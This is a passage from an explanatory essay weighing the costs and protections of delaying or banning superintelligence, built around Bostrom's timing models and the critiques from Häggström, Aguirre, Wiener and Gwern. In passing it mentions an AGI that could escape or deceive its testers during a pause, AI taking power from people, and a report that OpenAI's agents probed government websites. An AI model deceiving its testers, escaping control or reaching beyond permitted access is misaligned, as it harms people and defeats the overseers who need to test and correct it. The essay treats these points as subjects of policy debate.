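Experiments also have to use tasks that people can do without the machine, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare. This makes them bad at measuring results that people could not have reached alone, which matter most to the first question. Suppose an AI system gives each researcher who uses it a one in 10,000 chance a year of making a major discovery that would otherwise be out of reach. A trial that gave it to 100 researchers for a year would have only about a 1% chance of producing such a discovery. If a million researchers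 used the system, they would make about 100 a year. A small trial would probably miss rare disasters for the same reason.

A trial changes the tools of a few people and leaves everything around them as it was. Italian firms did not retrain their programmers in April 2023, because the ban might have ended at any moment. Under a permanent ban, firms might have hired more people and schools might have taught more programming, which would have reduced the loss. But programmers would also have missed every later improvement in the tools, which would have added to it. A withdrawal study can also overstate what people lose when a machine is never built. The Polish doctors, who were used to working with AI, might have done worse without it than doctors who had never used it.

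No experiment can settle this by giving superintelligence to some countries and not to others. It would affect every country, and the people it was tested on might not be able to withdraw it.

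## What limiting AI would cost or protect in the long run

No experiment can compare a world with superintelligence to one without it, so estimates of what people would lose in the long run by limiting AI have to rely on calculation and argument. These estimates depend heavily on whose lives count. A cure that arrives in thirty years will probably come too late for an eighty-year-old, but if humanity survives the wait, people born a thousand years from now will lose nothing because of it.

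### Why a delay might cost little

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying advanced technology. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could live in the supercluster for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of the good lives possible there. A one-percentage-point increase in the risk of never arriving would lose just as many on average. Nobody could realistically delay technology for millions of years, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept almost any realistic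 delay that makes extinction even slightly less likely.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. A permanent ban on AI would fit the second half of that definition if it kept people from ever developing the technology to settle other stars.

He also pointed out that speed matters more on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that people have duties to those who exist or will exist, but that nothing is lost if possible people are never born. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the technology arrives.

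### The 97% threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such 20-year-olds die each year, and if that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1/0.0007).

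Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence now kills everyone immediately. Compared with never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would on average have 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years left, two more than without the launch, even though they would almost certainly all die at once.

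The threshold is so high because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the thresholds would rise to about 98.6% for 1,400 years and two thirds for 60 years.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, while 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom asks how long a wait would be worthwhile.

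### How long to wait

Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today. If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, set r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

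years, or immediately if this is negative. In other words, people should wait for as long as another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives the delays in the second column below. The last column repeats the calculation for people who value each year of life 3% less than the one before.

| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3% discounting |
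|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

If future years of life are not discounted, an early AI launch is favoured when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If research reduces the risk by 1% a year, people die faster than the launch gets safer. At 90% a year, it removes most of the danger within two years. At 10%, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

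Discounting usually favours a longer wait because it makes the distant centuries of extra life less valuable. It also lowers the highest risk worth taking. In the choice between launching now and never launching, a 3% discount rate reduces that limit from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%, and the 29-year wait in the table disappears. With a big enough improvement in quality, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

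Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. Accounting for this makes the best delays longer, but he finds that it doesn't change the general pattern.

One simplification makes short delays look more harmful than they are. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. In the example where research removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula gives a delay of about nine years at the model's death rate and about twenty at the present one. The death rate for people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay without discounting is probably somewhere in between.

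### Moving fast, then pausing

So far the model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and putting it into general use. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but during the pause they can test the AGI itself and perhaps use it to help with the research.

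He expects this to bring very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. If so, a month of delay just after developers build AGI improves safety much more than a month of delay before then. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is better to speed up the work before AGI so that the period after it starts sooner.

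He also lets the length of the pause depend on safety tests, so developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works better than choosing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. The tests in his model can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The case for a late pause depends on controlling the system during the pause. If AGI could escape or deceive its testers before launch, much of the danger would come in the period that Bostrom treats as relatively productive. The argument also assumes that developers will stop once they have a working system and rivals close behind, when stopping may be hardest.

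### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects, among other things, that the paper measures how long and how well people live, when people also care about other things. Many want humanity to continue after they die. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd, and that few would answer 20% or even 1%.

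Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for those already alive. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. A wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to offset it, so it would probably favour waiting.

Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't address consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This objection doesn't depend on the numbers. A doctor may correctly calculate that an operation would lengthen a patient's life and still have no right to operate without permission. But consent raises a problem for those who favour limits too, because a healthy majority could vote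 for a delay that dying people would not accept.

Other critics point out that death is not the worst possible outcome. Suppose a launch has a 3% chance of success and a 0.2% chance of giving people 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary years are good, and otherwise kills everyone. The expected value falls from 42 good years to 39.2, less than the 40 people would have had anyway. So even a tiny chance of something worse than death can reverse the result near the 97% threshold. That chance matters much less if the launch will probably succeed.

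The model also averages over people. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, the simple model favors a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept this, so an increase in average life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself. Who gets the new medicine also matters, because the average could rise enormously even if most people never received it.

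Critics also object that people might find ways to live much longer without superintelligence, which would make waiting less risky. Bostrom agrees. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now (5 + 45/10). But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results are most useful to people who think it is unlikely.

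### Counting future generations

In the paper, Bostrom deliberately considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats aren't enough, because policymakers may follow the conclusion and ignore the restriction. He finds it especially odd to leave out future generations because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that they matter.

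Even modest concern for later generations can greatly change the best delay. In the example where the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by 10% each year, the best delay for people now alive is 9.4 years, and the launch then has a 19% risk of killing everyone. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations, they could wait almost twenty years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

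People who count every future life equally would wait much longer. If humanity could last a billion years and faced no other dangers, the same rate of progress would justify waiting about 170 years, until almost none of the risk from superintelligence remained. But if other disasters had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger, waiting would carry its own risk and the best delay would fall to about 38 years.

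### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that people can get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building it. If he is right, limiting AI would mean giving up much less. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines full AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the most capable people in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine all three at that level and allow many that don't.

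In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre allows systems that are extremely capable but narrow, such as AlphaGo, systems that act by themselves but can do little else, such as an automatic bidder in an auction, and systems that answer a wide range of questions but take no action. He thinks systems with two of the three traits (capability, breadth and autonomy) can be very useful but need careful management. People should make the important decisions, and developers should be able to state how likely a system is to exceed its limits and justify the figure. They might even prove mathematically that a person can always switch it off, though such proofs currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

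Aguirre argues that biologists and chemists with good tools could speed up medicine without a data centre full of artificial scientists. He admits that immortality and cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is much less dangerous than rushing, because people may not get another chance if a rushed attempt goes wrong. If superintelligence turns out to have benefits that nothing else can provide, people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit.

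That asymmetry holds for humanity as a whole but not for each person. At present rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, equal to roughly one in thirteen of those now alive. Most of them would be old or ill, the people Bostrom thinks have most to gain from an early launch. But good tools could also save some of them. If narrow AI led to a treatment for ageing, waiting would do much less harm, as in his example of the 50-year delay.

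Aguirre's claim that tools can provide almost everything people want is hard to check, and what they can provide depends partly on which systems regulators prohibit. A strict rule against autonomous general systems might have prevented OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which used about 10,000 agents. A narrower rule could have let the agents work on proofs as long as they took no actions outside mathematics. Such a rule would be harder to apply to medicine, because testing a drug requires someone to act in the world. A person could still approve each trial, which would slow research, but perhaps not by much, since trials take years.

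### Would superintelligence absorb power?

Aguirre argues in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, that superintelligence would take power away from people even when it did what they asked. If he is right, Tool AI would have another advantage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, quotes Aguirre's prediction that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "less and less bestow power" and instead absorb it. Clark takes this to mean that humanity might survive and still lose control of its future.

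Suppose a minister receives ten recommendations a day and has time to check each one. AI then improves the recommendations but also increases the number to ten thousand. If she still checks only ten, she leaves the rest waiting or approves them unread. If she approves them unread, she keeps the authority to refuse but no longer really makes the decisions, even though nobody has disobeyed her.

People might gladly accept this if the decisions were good, as passengers accept a pilot's, but passengers choose where to fly and can switch airlines. Once governments and companies depended on systems that nobody else could understand or replace, people might have no practical way to change course. A limit would then protect their ability to decide what happens next. Bostrom's calculation counts the loss of that ability only if it also makes their lives shorter or worse.

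Wiener had made a similar point in 1960, using the example of slavery. He wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have controlled their less intelligent masters. He feared that as machines became more capable, they would dominate people in the same way.

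One weakness of the analogy is that a machine, unlike a slave, might have no interests that could conflict with its master's. But Wiener had another argument that doesn't require the machine to want anything. He imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory to produce as much as possible. The factory does exactly what he ordered and fills the warehouses with bottles he can't sell, and he goes bankrupt because he didn't know he should have stopped it six months earlier.

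### Whether tools would remain tools

Tool AI is designed to avoid this problem by giving up some autonomy. A tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent carries it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer known as Gwern doubts that such a limit would last and argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. By Amdahl's law, if a person's approval takes half the time needed for each decision, a faster computer can at most double the speed. A competitor who removes the person can go much faster.

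Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools. Any agent can act as a tool by making a recommendation and doing nothing else, so an agent should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever taking action helps. For example, a program that can choose which experiment to run next may learn more from ten experiments than a program given ten chosen in advance.

This argument resembles the one from extra options and has similar weaknesses. An agent with more options does better only if it chooses well among them, and a mistake can do far more harm when nobody checks it first. Gwern acknowledges that agents must learn when not to act, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption. The argument therefore shows that there will be strong pressure to turn tools into agents, but not that people will be unable to resist it.

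There is already much evidence of that pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. The agents that now do much of Anthropic's AI research show how useful autonomy can be, even under supervision.

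A company that builds only tools may therefore lose customers to one that builds agents. The two laboratories that compete for a grant face a similar problem, and a rule that covers both can solve it. But a rule for AI would have to cover developers in many countries. It would also have to define a tool so that they couldn't easily get around the rule by adding a few lines of code that carry out every recommendation the tool makes. The harder this is, the more likely people are to lose the benefits that a limit rules out without getting the protection.

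### Delay, restriction and permanent bans

A delay mainly harms the people who die or suffer while waiting for AI's benefits. It does little harm to later generations as long as it ends, and may greatly benefit them if researchers use the time well. Restricting how AI is used can do less harm than delaying it, because people keep the uses they value most. For example, hospitals could use an AI system to design drugs while the law prohibited letting it control weapons. But this protects people only if the system stays within the restriction and is safe to build, because rules about use can't prevent harm from building it.

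A permanent ban on superintelligence could do the most harm. If superintelligence is the only way to cure some diseases, people would go on dying of them forever. If people could eventually find the same cures with less powerful tools, the main harm would be the extra time it took. Supporters could still argue that these losses are better than extinction. But a permanent ban is harder to defend if safety research keeps making progress, because a long delay would then give most of the same protection.

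Bostrom worries that a temporary pause might become permanent, and compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. If they were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons for delay. A pause could also backfire by moving work to less careful countries or secret military projects, or by allowing better chips to accumulate, which could make progress more abrupt afterwards.

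He considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up, though that may also make it too short. A government ban can last longer but may exempt the military. An international ban avoids some of these problems if inspectors can verify compliance, but if it lasted too long, the work could not continue anywhere else. Enforcing it might also require dangerous political powers.

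### The dispute in practice

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. This would delay development with no fixed end date. The public support condition resembles Häggström's demand for consent, though neither the statement nor Häggström specifies exactly how to measure support or consent. Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite global ban, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

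Amodei has moved towards slowing AI development. Häggström criticised Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, for describing many dangers while insisting on pushing ahead. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI reported that he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

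Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. Bostrom describes a similar voluntary pause, but by a developer that already has AGI.

CBS News reported in September that President Donald Trump had refused to slow AI down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press reported that he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios reported that the United States and China had also agreed to hold talks on superintelligence. Talks are far from a treaty, but without some agreement between the two countries, a strict limit in one might mainly give the other a lead.

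In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. This is much milder than a ban, but ten 90-day waits in a row would add about two and a half years if developers would otherwise have started at once. In Bostrom's model, a delay of about that length is often best. But he expects a pause to improve safety most just after developers build AGI, and most of these waits would probably come earlier.
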